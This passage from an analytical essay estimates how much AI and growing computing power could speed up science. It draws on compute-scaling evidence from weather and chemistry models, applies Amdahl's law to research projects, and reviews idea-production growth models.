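| Weather model, horizontal and vertical grid | 4 | 16 times | A grid 3.1 times finer |
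| Coupled cluster, by number of atoms | 7 | 128 times | 1.9 times as many atoms |

A small gain in detail can still matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold. Climate models with coarse grids only approximate thunderstorms, which makes their projections less certain. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) explains that models with cells under 5 kilometres can simulate the storms directly, so going from 9 kilometres to 2.9 would cross that threshold. Simulating cloud formation properly requires cells of about 1 kilometre, according to *Exascale applications*. Going from 9 kilometres to 1 would take 729 times the computing power with an exponent of three, or 6,561 times with an exponent of four. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, reaching those levels would take between seven and ten years.

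Even the coarser of these storm models need very large computers. One with 3.3-kilometre cells simulated about 420 days of weather per day on 8,192 nodes of Frontier, an American supercomputer. At that rate, simulating a century would take 87 days. Climate scientists need to repeat a simulation many times to separate trends from chance variation, and 50 runs of the century would take about 12 years.

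### What past growth bought

The best historical evidence on whether more computing power improves results comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022). In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, they collected records of performance and computing power in weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, along with chess and Go. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, which assumes that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of improvement. They then credited computing with the share of the variation in performance that the line accounted for.

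| What they measured | Observations | Change with ten times the computing | Share credited to computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | Error 0.33°F lower | 94% |
| US temperature forecasts, seven days ahead | 18 | Error 0.30°F lower | 73% |
| Predicted protein structures, scored out of 100 | 5 | 6.7 points higher | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

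Three-day temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, were off by an average of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017. The agency's computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. In all these fields, exponential growth in computing power was accompanied by roughly linear gains.

The shares in the last column are probably too high. Computing power, the number of weather satellites and the quality of the software all rose steadily for decades, so a straight-line fit attributes some of the gains from satellites and software to computing. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use bigger machines. They argue that computing still caused much of the improvement, because forecasters test whether longer calculations give better results before buying a new computer. Those tests are good evidence that computing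 helps, but they don't establish that its share of the improvement was 94%.

The paper's appendix reports a stricter test of whether performance improved most when computing power grew most. The effect still held for three-day forecasts, but computing power accounted for only 37% of the variation. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, it accounted for 8% or less, and the effect was not statistically significant. This test could understate the effect, since forecasters may need several years to make full use of a new machine.

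The protein result is the weakest. Of about 200 papers on protein-folding programs, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing used. Two of the five programs were AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which also introduced new methods. The appendix has a cleaner comparison, in which a University of Washington group ran one program, Rosetta, with increasing amounts of computing. The text reports gains of 3 to 8% for each tenfold increase, but the regression coefficients are only 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one point out of 100. The gain was 6.7 points when the method could change too. Most of the improvement credited to computing therefore seems to have needed new methods as well.

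For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies, but only BP's data were good enough. They estimate that, with the same computing power, the drilling success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easier sites. BP's computing power grew about 70% a year, which by their estimate added about 10 points a year. Because these two trends mostly cancel, a small error in the estimated decline would greatly change the estimated benefit of computing. In the stricter test, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 43 points to 22.

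It's also unclear how far the straight line continues. Thompson and colleagues fitted a second curve to the three-day forecasts, in which each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by about 8%. It accounts for 92% of the variation, almost as much as the straight line. But halving the 2017 error to 1.5°F would take about 35,000 times the computing power if the straight line holds, and about 300 million times if the second curve does. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, reaching those levels would take 11 and 21 years respectively.

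### Whether learned models changed the relation

With learned weather models, forecast quality no longer depends on computing power as it once did. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly plain neural network for about six hours on 32 GPUs. Its forecasts for 2020 were more accurate than those of the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model and matched those of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind that took about four weeks to train on 32 comparable chips. The newer network needed roughly a seventeenth as many operations, so in this case a better design was worth more than three years of growth in computing power. As with FourCastNet 3, the training time excludes the work of assembling the weather record that the network learned from.

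The relation between computing power and error also looks different among the learned models themselves. Subramanian and colleagues trained networks of many sizes with amounts of computing power that ranged over a factor of a thousand, and the error fell along a smooth curve. They then trained two larger networks, with 5 and 37.5 times the most computing power used before, and both had larger errors than the curve predicted. Their training repeated the same weather data 6 and 14 times, and they had most likely begun to memorise it. Techniques that discourage memorising reduced the error a little, but not to the predicted level.

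Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five learned weather models in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*. Ten times as much training data reduced the models' loss, an average squared error, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. The typical error therefore fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8, a much larger reduction than the 8% per tenfold increase in computing for NOAA's forecasts. But these were six-hour forecasts, which are much easier, and Yu and colleagues counted data again each time a model reused it. The trend can't continue indefinitely on one historical record.

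For interatomic potentials, the gains depend strongly on the design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. In each case the error fell as a power of the computing used for training:

error = constant × computing^(−exponent)

A network that had to learn from examples that rotating a molecule also rotates the forces on its atoms had an exponent of 0.14. The best network with this rule built in had an exponent of 0.40. Halving the error therefore takes about 130 times as much computing with the first design, but less than 6 times as much with the second. A 98-fold increase in computing would reduce the first network's error by a factor of 1.9 and the second's by a factor of 6.3.

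With curves like these, error falls exponentially as computing power grows exponentially, which is an improvement on the historical pattern. However, this error is the difference from DFT results, not from experimental results.

The exponents don't carry over well from one test to another either. Keane and colleagues trained three kinds of potential on between 10,000 and 1.16 million structures, which they chose in ten different ways. For the same network, the exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on how they chose the data. Networks did best when the training set contained the same chemistry as the test. Several methods designed to pick a varied training set did worse than choosing at random, so careful selection may not reduce the number of simulations needed.

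Keane and colleagues also found that as the amount of data grew, errors in energy fell faster than errors in forces. Simulating moving atoms requires accurate forces, so a forecast from energy errors alone would be too optimistic.

### What sets the limits

Training data will probably run short before computing power does. Wood and colleagues suspect that the size of their dataset already limits UMA, even with about 500 million structures. Real weather adds only one year of data each year, so weather modellers who want much more have to simulate it. The computing power this takes rises with the same exponents as before.

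Suppose training a surrogate with a 2.6-kilometre grid required 37 years of simulated weather, the same number of years used to train FourCastNet 3. The ARP-GEM2 model takes about a million processor-hours to simulate one year at that resolution, so producing the training data would take about 37 million processor-hours. With a 1.3-kilometre grid, it would take about 300 million.

Numerical precision is another constraint. Many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with 8-bit numbers, which carry one or two digits, so chipmakers have designed AI chips mainly for those. Nvidia's H100 can do about 30 times as many 8-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones, and the later B300 has much less 64-bit capacity than the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power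 in 8-bit operations, so a 98-fold increase on that measure could mean a far smaller increase in the computing power available to 64-bit simulations.

Some scientists can get around the precision problem. *More reliable forecasts with less precise computations* argued in 2014 that weather models could save energy by using fewer digits, and use that energy to run finer grids. The European weather centre switched its forecasts to 32-bit numbers in 2021. Programmers can also combine many low-precision operations into one precise one, though they lose some of the speed gain. The problem is serious for some quantum chemistry, but less so for weather, where errors in the starting measurements are much larger than rounding errors.

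Waiting on memory can waste even more of a chip's capacity. Yu and colleagues found that Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, used 37% of an H100's peak speed during training and GraphCast used only 1%, because GraphCast spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. A chip that calculated twice as fast but had the same memory would hardly speed up GraphCast. Newer chips also have better memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some simulations should also benefit from the better memory.

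Energy limits may stop the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold so far would draw over 10 gigawatts. Data centres use roughly twice as much power as their chips, or about 20 gigawatts in total. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be 98 times greater after five years. If, for illustration, chips also do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, that computing power would need 18 times as much electricity, or about 365 gigawatts, which is around three-quarters of average US electricity use. A forecast of five more years of such growth therefore has to assume either much faster gains in efficiency or a very large amount of new power generation.

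### How much of it science could get

Epoch AI's 2.5-fold growth rate is down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

Very little of this computing power belongs to scientists. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the share held by governments and universities has shrunk. AI developers' computing power is also growing faster than the rest of the market's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled, according to Epoch AI.

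Budgets matter more than shares because much of the growth in chip sales comes from companies spending more, and a laboratory with a fixed budget gains only from falling prices. The table shows what four cases would mean for a simulation whose computing needs rise with the fourth power of its resolution. The last column uses Thompson and colleagues' straight line for three-day forecasts. The changes in share are invented, as is the assumption that a dollar buys 40% more computing each year.

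| Science's position over five years | Growth in its computing | Finer grid | Fall in forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 5.4 times | 1.5 times | 0.24°F |
| Share of world computing halves | 49 times | 2.6 times | 0.56°F |
| Share stays the same | 98 times | 3.1 times | 0.66°F |
| Share rises tenfold | 980 times | 5.6 times | 0.99°F |

The first two cases look the most realistic, which suggests planning for a 5- to 50-fold increase. Science could get more if governments bought many more chips, or if AI companies gave away more of their capacity, as Meta did when it ran the molecular calculations for UMA on idle servers. But the computing power a simulation needs rises so steeply with its resolution that science's exact share matters little for detail. Ten times the share would make the grid only 1.8 times finer.

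The share matters much more for work that scientists can split into many separate runs, such as queries to a surrogate, because ten times the computing power then gives ten times as many answers. Training a surrogate on existing data can also take little computing power. Yu and colleagues' experiments took over 430,000 GPU-hours in total. Epoch AI counted chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and one per cent of them could repeat all of those experiments in about three hours.

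## Adding up the time a research project takes

More computing power shortens only the parts of a project that run on a computer. To estimate how much sooner the whole project will finish, a forecaster splits it into tasks, estimates each task's share of the total time and its speed-up, and adds up the time that remains:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (sum over all tasks of share of time ÷ speed-up)

This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only as far as its work can be split among them.

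Suppose 60% of a project's time is thinking (including reading, planning, analysing data and writing), 30% is laboratory work and 10% is unavoidable waiting, for example while cells grow. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, thinking takes 0.6% of the original time, laboratory work 1.2% and waiting still 10%. The total is 11.8%, so the project goes about 8.5 times faster. Averaging the three speed-ups (100, 25 and 1), weighted by their shares of the original time, would give 68, which is eight times too high.

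| Change to the example | Time left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 8.5 times |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 11.2% | 8.9 times |
| Laboratory work takes no time at all | 10.6% | 9.4 times |
| Waiting halves | 6.8% | 15 times |
| Waiting disappears | 1.8% | 56 times |

Waiting takes 10% of the original project time, so unless it is shortened, the project can't go more than 10 times faster, however good the AI is. An error in the waiting share therefore changes the estimate far more than an error in either speed-up. If waiting were 5% of the project, with the rest in the same proportions, the project would go 14.5 times faster, and if it were 20%, only 4.6 times faster.

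Each research task's share of a project has to be measured in elapsed time, because working hours leave out most of the delays. Some delays aren't part of any research task. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data, hiring and visas, each of which can take months.

Waiting can take up most of a project's time even when AI does all the thinking and no laboratory is involved. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) timed AI agents doing machine-learning research. On one benchmark, waiting and getting work graded took 76 to 91% of the elapsed time across six runs. If the agents had thought instantly, they would have finished those runs only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

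### Nine tasks in biomedicine

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) applied this method to biomedical research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They split a project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. They count running the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

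Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 speed-up figures from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or much higher, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. They used the low group to estimate how much AI could already speed up a whole project, and chose a factor of 2 for both kinds of task. From the high group they chose 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive ones, as a scenario for future AI that does expert-level research with little or no supervision. Their search ended in March 2025, so the factor of 2 describes much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

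They then worked through a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Three of those 12 months are spent waiting for biological processes that nothing can speed up. The table gives their results and adds one row with lower, invented speed-ups.

| Cognitive speed-up | Physical speed-up | Months left of 36 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 19.5 | 1.8 times |
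| None | 25 | 27.4 | 1.3 times |
| 100 | None | 12.2 | 3 times |
| 10 (invented) | 5 (invented) | 7.2 | 5 times |
| 100 | 25 | 3.6 | 10 times |

In the last row, the three months of waiting have grown from 8% of the project to 83%.

Hebenstreit and colleagues wanted to rely on evidence about current methods, so they left out the possibility that simulations will replace biological experiments, or that AI will choose experiments so well that fewer are needed. They say that such changes could reduce the three months. Their tenfold result is therefore an estimate for research done much as it is today, and it doesn't show whether simulation will remove the waiting, as some of the boldest forecasts assume.

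### How comparable the speed-ups are

The factor of 100 is based on three results from cognitive tasks, and each measures something different. In one, PaperQA2, an AI system that reviews scientific literature, wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes. Human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours, but that figure comes from a 2008 piece about the writers of featured articles, Wikipedia's highest grade. In another, an AI agent took 5 minutes to do a genetic analysis that two university facilities list at 10 to 12 hours.

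The third system, BioResearcher, completed a cycle of computer-based research in 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. The reported speed-up of 150 to 300 times is based on all 168 hours in each week. With 40 working hours a week, it would be 35 to 70 times. Elapsed time is the right measure for Amdahl's law, but the PaperQA2 comparison uses working hours, so the two figures shouldn't be averaged.

The physical figures are weaker still. Three of the 12 come from one protein-engineering laboratory. Its project took six months, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months, which gives a speed-up of 1 to 2 times. Its other two figures, 3 to 6 and 15 to 50, are estimates of what better planning and continuous operation could achieve. Another figure, a speed-up of 100, is a doctoral student's anecdote. Two more compare the Liverpool robot's throughput with that of a person doing one experiment at a time,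 but higher throughput shortens a project only if its experiments can run side by side.

Figures from a commercial laboratory that runs experiments remotely for its customers illustrate the difference between speeding up a task and speeding up a project. The laboratory claims to produce data 90 times faster than usual, in 24 hours instead of three months, but says that the average time to publication falls by about half, from 1.96 years to one year.

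The best evidence of how much AI speeds up a whole stretch of research comes from a drug for lung scarring. The company that developed it reported going from discovery to a candidate for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of the usual five to six years or more. That is more than three times as fast, but it compares one successful project with an industry norm.

Hebenstreit and colleagues themselves warn about most of these problems, including unsuitable baselines, the confusion of speed with throughput, and the tendency to publish only good results. The factors of 25 and 100 show what automation has done or might do on selected tasks, so they are poor evidence for what it will do across all tasks. This weakness has a limited effect on the estimate, because in the table, cutting the cognitive factor by 90% and the physical factor by 80% only halves the overall speed-up.

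### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led and published in prominent journals. The projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the hypothetical one, but a similar share of the time, 73%, went to cognitive tasks. Experiments took about 20 months, publication 14 and data analysis 12.

The researchers then judged whether future AI could have sped up each task in their own project by the maximum factor. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought a factor of 100 was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven thought 25 was too high for running experiments. But five found a factor of 100 plausible for data analysis. Four found it plausible for writing the paper, and two others thought AI could speed up the writing even more.

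The people who raised these doubts know how research time is spent, but there were only eight of them, and they had seen the published speed-ups before they answered. They also weren't asked for their own estimates, so someone who answered "too high" could have thought the right speed-up was 50 or 2.

Several researchers gave concrete reasons. For example, one had to take blood from 200 people, which couldn't be sped up, and another was measuring an effect three months after a treatment. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

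The estimated length of a project can depend heavily on whether a single task, such as peer review, is classed as work for AI or for humans. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Nearly all of the 17 weeks is spent waiting for someone to start. AI reviewers could eliminate almost all of this wait, but faster AI would barely shorten it if journals kept human reviewers.

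The researchers' own average project takes 72 months. If a quarter of the laboratory time is unavoidable, as in the hypothetical project, and everything else speeds up by the maximum factors, the project would take about 6 months, a speed-up of 12. If publication still takes 14 months, the project would take about 20 months, a speed-up of only 3.7. However, other scientists can read and build on an unreviewed manuscript, so a forecast about a whole field could reasonably leave out most of the publication delay.

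### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Amodei reaches a similar factor of ten differently, by considering the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. His analogy is an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

He lists five factors that could limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Legal rules and people's habits slow work down, and the laws of physics set absolute limits.

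Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology greatly, because he thinks a few discoveries drive most of its progress. These are mainly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and gene editing. He guesses that there is about one a year and that together they account for over half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes. He concludes that far more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

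Part of the 25 years in the CRISPR example went on gathering facts that nobody could have deduced in the 1980s. Biologists needed experiments to show, in 2007, that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and to work out, in 2012, how its best-known enzyme cuts DNA. Leading scientists may also make repeated discoveries partly because success brings them money and equipment.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and each takes a fixed time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many discoveries don't depend on each other and AI could pursue them at the same time. He regards a minimum delay as fixed, but leaves fairly open how much progress could happen within a decade.

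### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats the estimate as a case of Amdahl's law. Liang models work as a long series of decisions. An AI can make the routine ones by guessing what the person in charge would want, but a person has to make the novel ones. If one decision in ten is novel, a task twice as long needs twice as much human effort, no matter how well the AI handles the rest. Liang supposes that about 90% of the labour in science is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each building on the last. Even if AI did the routine part instantly, science could go only 10 times faster.

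The agreement with Amodei is weak evidence for Liang's model, because the 90% and 10% are not measurements. Any estimate of a tenfold speed-up implies that 10% of the time remains, regardless of what fills it. Amodei also expects AI to speed up insight more than most things, and his remark about 1,000 years goes well beyond a tenfold limit. Liang concedes that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of sequential insight in a few days. Attributing the remaining 10% to slow experiments would be closer to Amodei's argument, but Liang's model covers only mental work, not physical waiting.

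Later results in mathematics test whether new insight needs a person. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 groups of results in October 2026. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. OpenAI also used up to 10,000 agents on one problem about the equations of fluid flow, and they produced a computer-checked proof. This is strong evidence against Liang's claim that adding agents does not help with novel work, at least where a computer can check the answer. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects reviewing and absorbing the results to become the slow part.

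### Thinking instead of testing

Amdahl's law treats each task's original share of the time as given, but a clever enough researcher might not need to do all the same tasks. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes this argument in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It starts with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

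The supplement then argues that scientists are less constrained than the shopper, because thinking can replace experiments. The answer may already be in old data. If not, a good thinker might find a faster test, run many rough tests at once, or combine several questions in one experiment. They might also build faster experimental equipment, or design a device that works whichever of ten guesses is true.

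The baker from earlier could use the fourth of these. The baker needs three learning rounds to find the effects of salt, water and rising time by changing one at a time. If the baker instead bakes all eight combinations of high and low values, a single round is enough to find all three effects and to see whether the three factors affect each other.

Such savings can greatly increase a project's overall speed-up. Suppose the 10% of waiting in the first example consists of five rounds of 2% each. If better planning cuts these to two rounds, the overall speed-up rises from 8.5 to 17. If a faster test also halves the time each round takes, it rises to 26.

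Drug trials are a realistic place to save time. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting a benefit takes a very large study. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked very well, received approval in nine months.

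Running many rough tests averages out random errors but doesn't remove an error that all the tests share, and the supplement doesn't discuss this limit. If a drug is toxic only after the liver has processed it, a thousand tests on skin cells will all miss the danger.

### Two historical examples

If Anyone Builds It cites the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people removing bottlenecks. By its account, planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment.

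If the last two of the project's 13 years produced more than half of the map, work in those years went at least 5.5 times as fast as in the first 11. Yet the whole project went only 1.15 times as fast as planned, taking 13 years instead of 15, though the planners may have counted on better machines from the start. Removing the bottleneck helped later research far more than it helped the project itself. OpenAI notes that the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen about ten-millionfold since 2003, to a few hundred dollars.

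The second example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to the supplement, eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data by measuring how the sun bent starlight during the eclipse of May 1919. It argues that the delay did not slow progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could tell it was right.

The wait was shorter than eight years, since Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. The eight-year figure starts from his 1911 prediction, which gave only half the correct bending of light. Anyone who had accepted that prediction without a test would have been wrong. But Einstein found the mistake by further reasoning, which supports the supplement's main point.

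But the reasoning depended on Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had spent decades measuring. The faster tests suggested in the supplement, such as comparing clocks on satellites, also depend on somebody having already built the satellites. The example shows that a brilliant thinker can get much more out of existing measurements than others do, but it is weaker evidence that thinking can replace measurements nobody has made.

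Biology has a severe shortage of such measurements. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, which recommends faster experiments and better measuring tools. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) add that records of past patients mostly reveal correlations. If patients who took a drug lived longer, they may have been healthier to begin with. Tomašev and colleagues think that AI should use old data and simulations to discard bad ideas, and that the remaining ideas will still need real experiments.

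Improving the thinking in a research project can even increase the time spent waiting. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI designs treatments for smaller and smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from, so recruitment may take longer.

### Where the sum goes wrong

Adding up the time each task takes gives a project's length only if the tasks happen one after another. Wang (2026) explains in *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on designing computer chips, that the length of a real project depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Suppose a mouse study takes 12 months, and the team spends eight of those months analysing other data. The project takes 12 months, and making the analysis 100 times faster doesn't shorten it. If we added up the tasks, we would wrongly conclude that the faster analysis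 cut the project from 20 months to about 12. Hebenstreit and colleagues ignore both overlaps like this and periods when a project stands idle. They believe the two roughly cancel out, but they don't test this.

The method also estimates how long one project takes, not how many a field completes. If a laboratory runs five three-year projects at a time, it finishes about 1.7 a year. If AI makes each project 8.5 times faster and lets the laboratory run 50 at once, it finishes about 142 a year, or 85 times as many. Computer scientists make a similar point with Gustafson's law, which holds that extra processors are often most useful for doing more work in the same time. But if five projects each need the result of the one before, the series still takes 1.8 years instead of 15, and being able to run 49 other projects at the same time doesn't shorten it. Completing 85 times as many projects also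 may not produce 85 times as much progress.

A failed experiment can send a team back to the design stage, so the total time is the time for one pass multiplied by the number of passes. If a project normally needs five passes and careful AI planning reduces that to two, an 8.5-fold speed-up becomes about 21-fold. If careless planning doubles the number of passes, the speed-up falls to about 4.2-fold. One of the eight researchers said they had spent 12 months on experiments that optimised the wrong thing, and wondered whether a faster AI with human-level judgement would have done any better.

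Speeding up one task can also create a queue at the next, for example when robots make samples faster than experts can verify them. If AI agents propose more experiments than a laboratory can run, each new one waits longer than the last, unless someone discards the weaker proposals first.

New methods can add tasks as well as remove them. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) observes that an AI can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but a scientist may need days or weeks to check them. If writing the code used to take four weeks and checking the AI's version takes two, the task is only about twice as fast.

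Finally, an AI that can do each task in a project may still be unable to do the whole project. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents completed several large stages of an analysis when researchers tested the stages separately, but lost track of parts of the analysis when they had to do all of it. Until agents can manage the whole sequence, forecasts should include the time people spend connecting the stages and catching mistakes.

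## Growth models that turn research effort into progress

Adding up tasks gives the length of one project. To estimate how fast a whole field or economy advances, economists treat research as a kind of production, in which researchers and equipment go in and better technology comes out. Their standard equation, the idea production function, grew out of the economist Charles Jones's work in the 1990s. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this version:

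growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. S is research effort, counted in researchers or their equivalent. The constant α scales the formula to match today's rate of progress.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.75, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast.

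The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With a β of 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to less than a fifth of its previous value if research effort stays the same. Keeping the growth rate steady would take about nine times as much effort.

### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise it as finding that the effective number of researchers has risen about twentyfold since 1930, while technology has kept improving at roughly the same rate. Each researcher therefore adds about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as in 1930. This figure depends on measuring progress in percentages, since a 1% improvement today is a bigger absolute step than it was then.

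Steady progress within industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has also needed ever more research, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

It is hard to estimate λ and β separately, because research effort and technology rose together. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio of λ to β is about 0.3 either way, and this ratio sets the long-run growth rate:

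long-run growth of technology = growth of research effort × λ ÷ β

If research effort grows 4% a year, close to its past average, technology therefore improves by 1.25% a year.

AI could change λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent crowding arises because less able people join as research expands. That would not apply to copies of an AI system, so λ might be closer to 1. But copies of one system may be more likely than people to have the same idea, which would lower λ.

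### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as what the 1.25% rate would produce in 100 years. Fitting that into ten years requires technology to improve ten times as fast. With λ at 0.75, that takes 10^(1 ÷ 0.75) = 21.5 times as much research effort. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or 29-fold over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620 (21.5 × 29), which they round to 600.

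That figure is a little low. Growth of 4% a year for a century multiplies effort by 50, not 29, which raises the requirement to about 1,100. Both figures assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day. If effort grows at a steady rate instead, the equation gives a requirement of about 2,600.

These figures are all tiny compared with the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse project for the ten years after AI systems collectively match human researchers. They get this projection by multiplying three trends.

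| Growth over the decade | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training a model | None | 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

Their closing argument gives the lower total as ten billion, but ten million fits the fivefold yearly growth in their table. They calculate that even the lower total would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade. They treat a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the number of AI researchers, but point out that using the efficiency gain to make each researcher smarter could be worth more.

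The calculation applies the equation far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Research effort took most of a century to grow twentyfold, but in the calculation it grows ten-million-fold in a decade. In an article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though the experiments would still take time to run.

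### Making room for experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs more than thinking. They split research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 approximates the share of American research spending that pays for labour, but only roughly, since some of that labour is physical. If P stays fixed, C has to rise by 600^(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 9,300 times, to raise S 600-fold. They allow for 10,000. Under the stricter requirement that S rise 2,600-fold, C has to rise about 75,000 times, which is still less than a hundredth of their conservative projection.

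They also argue that experiments would not prevent the speed-up. They measure average progress across all technology, so fast fields could make up for slow ones. Experiments would become far more useful because AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing them and analysing the results. The high returns would attract investment in equipment, and people and later robots would do the physical work. AI systems could also train specifically for research, master many fields, and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

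The argument about better experiments and more equipment is the strongest, because these are what is in short supply. Training AI systems specifically for research mostly adds thinking, which is already abundant in the model. Averaging across fields has a drawback that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in a footnote. When a field's products become very cheap, the field can shrink as a share of the economy, so its rapid progress counts for less.

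Another footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, contains a version of the model that is much less favourable to their conclusion. Suppose researchers first do the work that they can easily split up, and after that mostly wait for experiments that have to happen in order. The growth rate might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort:

growth rate of technology = θ × ln(S)

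Here θ (theta) is a constant. If the equation matches today's conditions, a ten-million-fold rise in effort increases growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade is then no longer clear, especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

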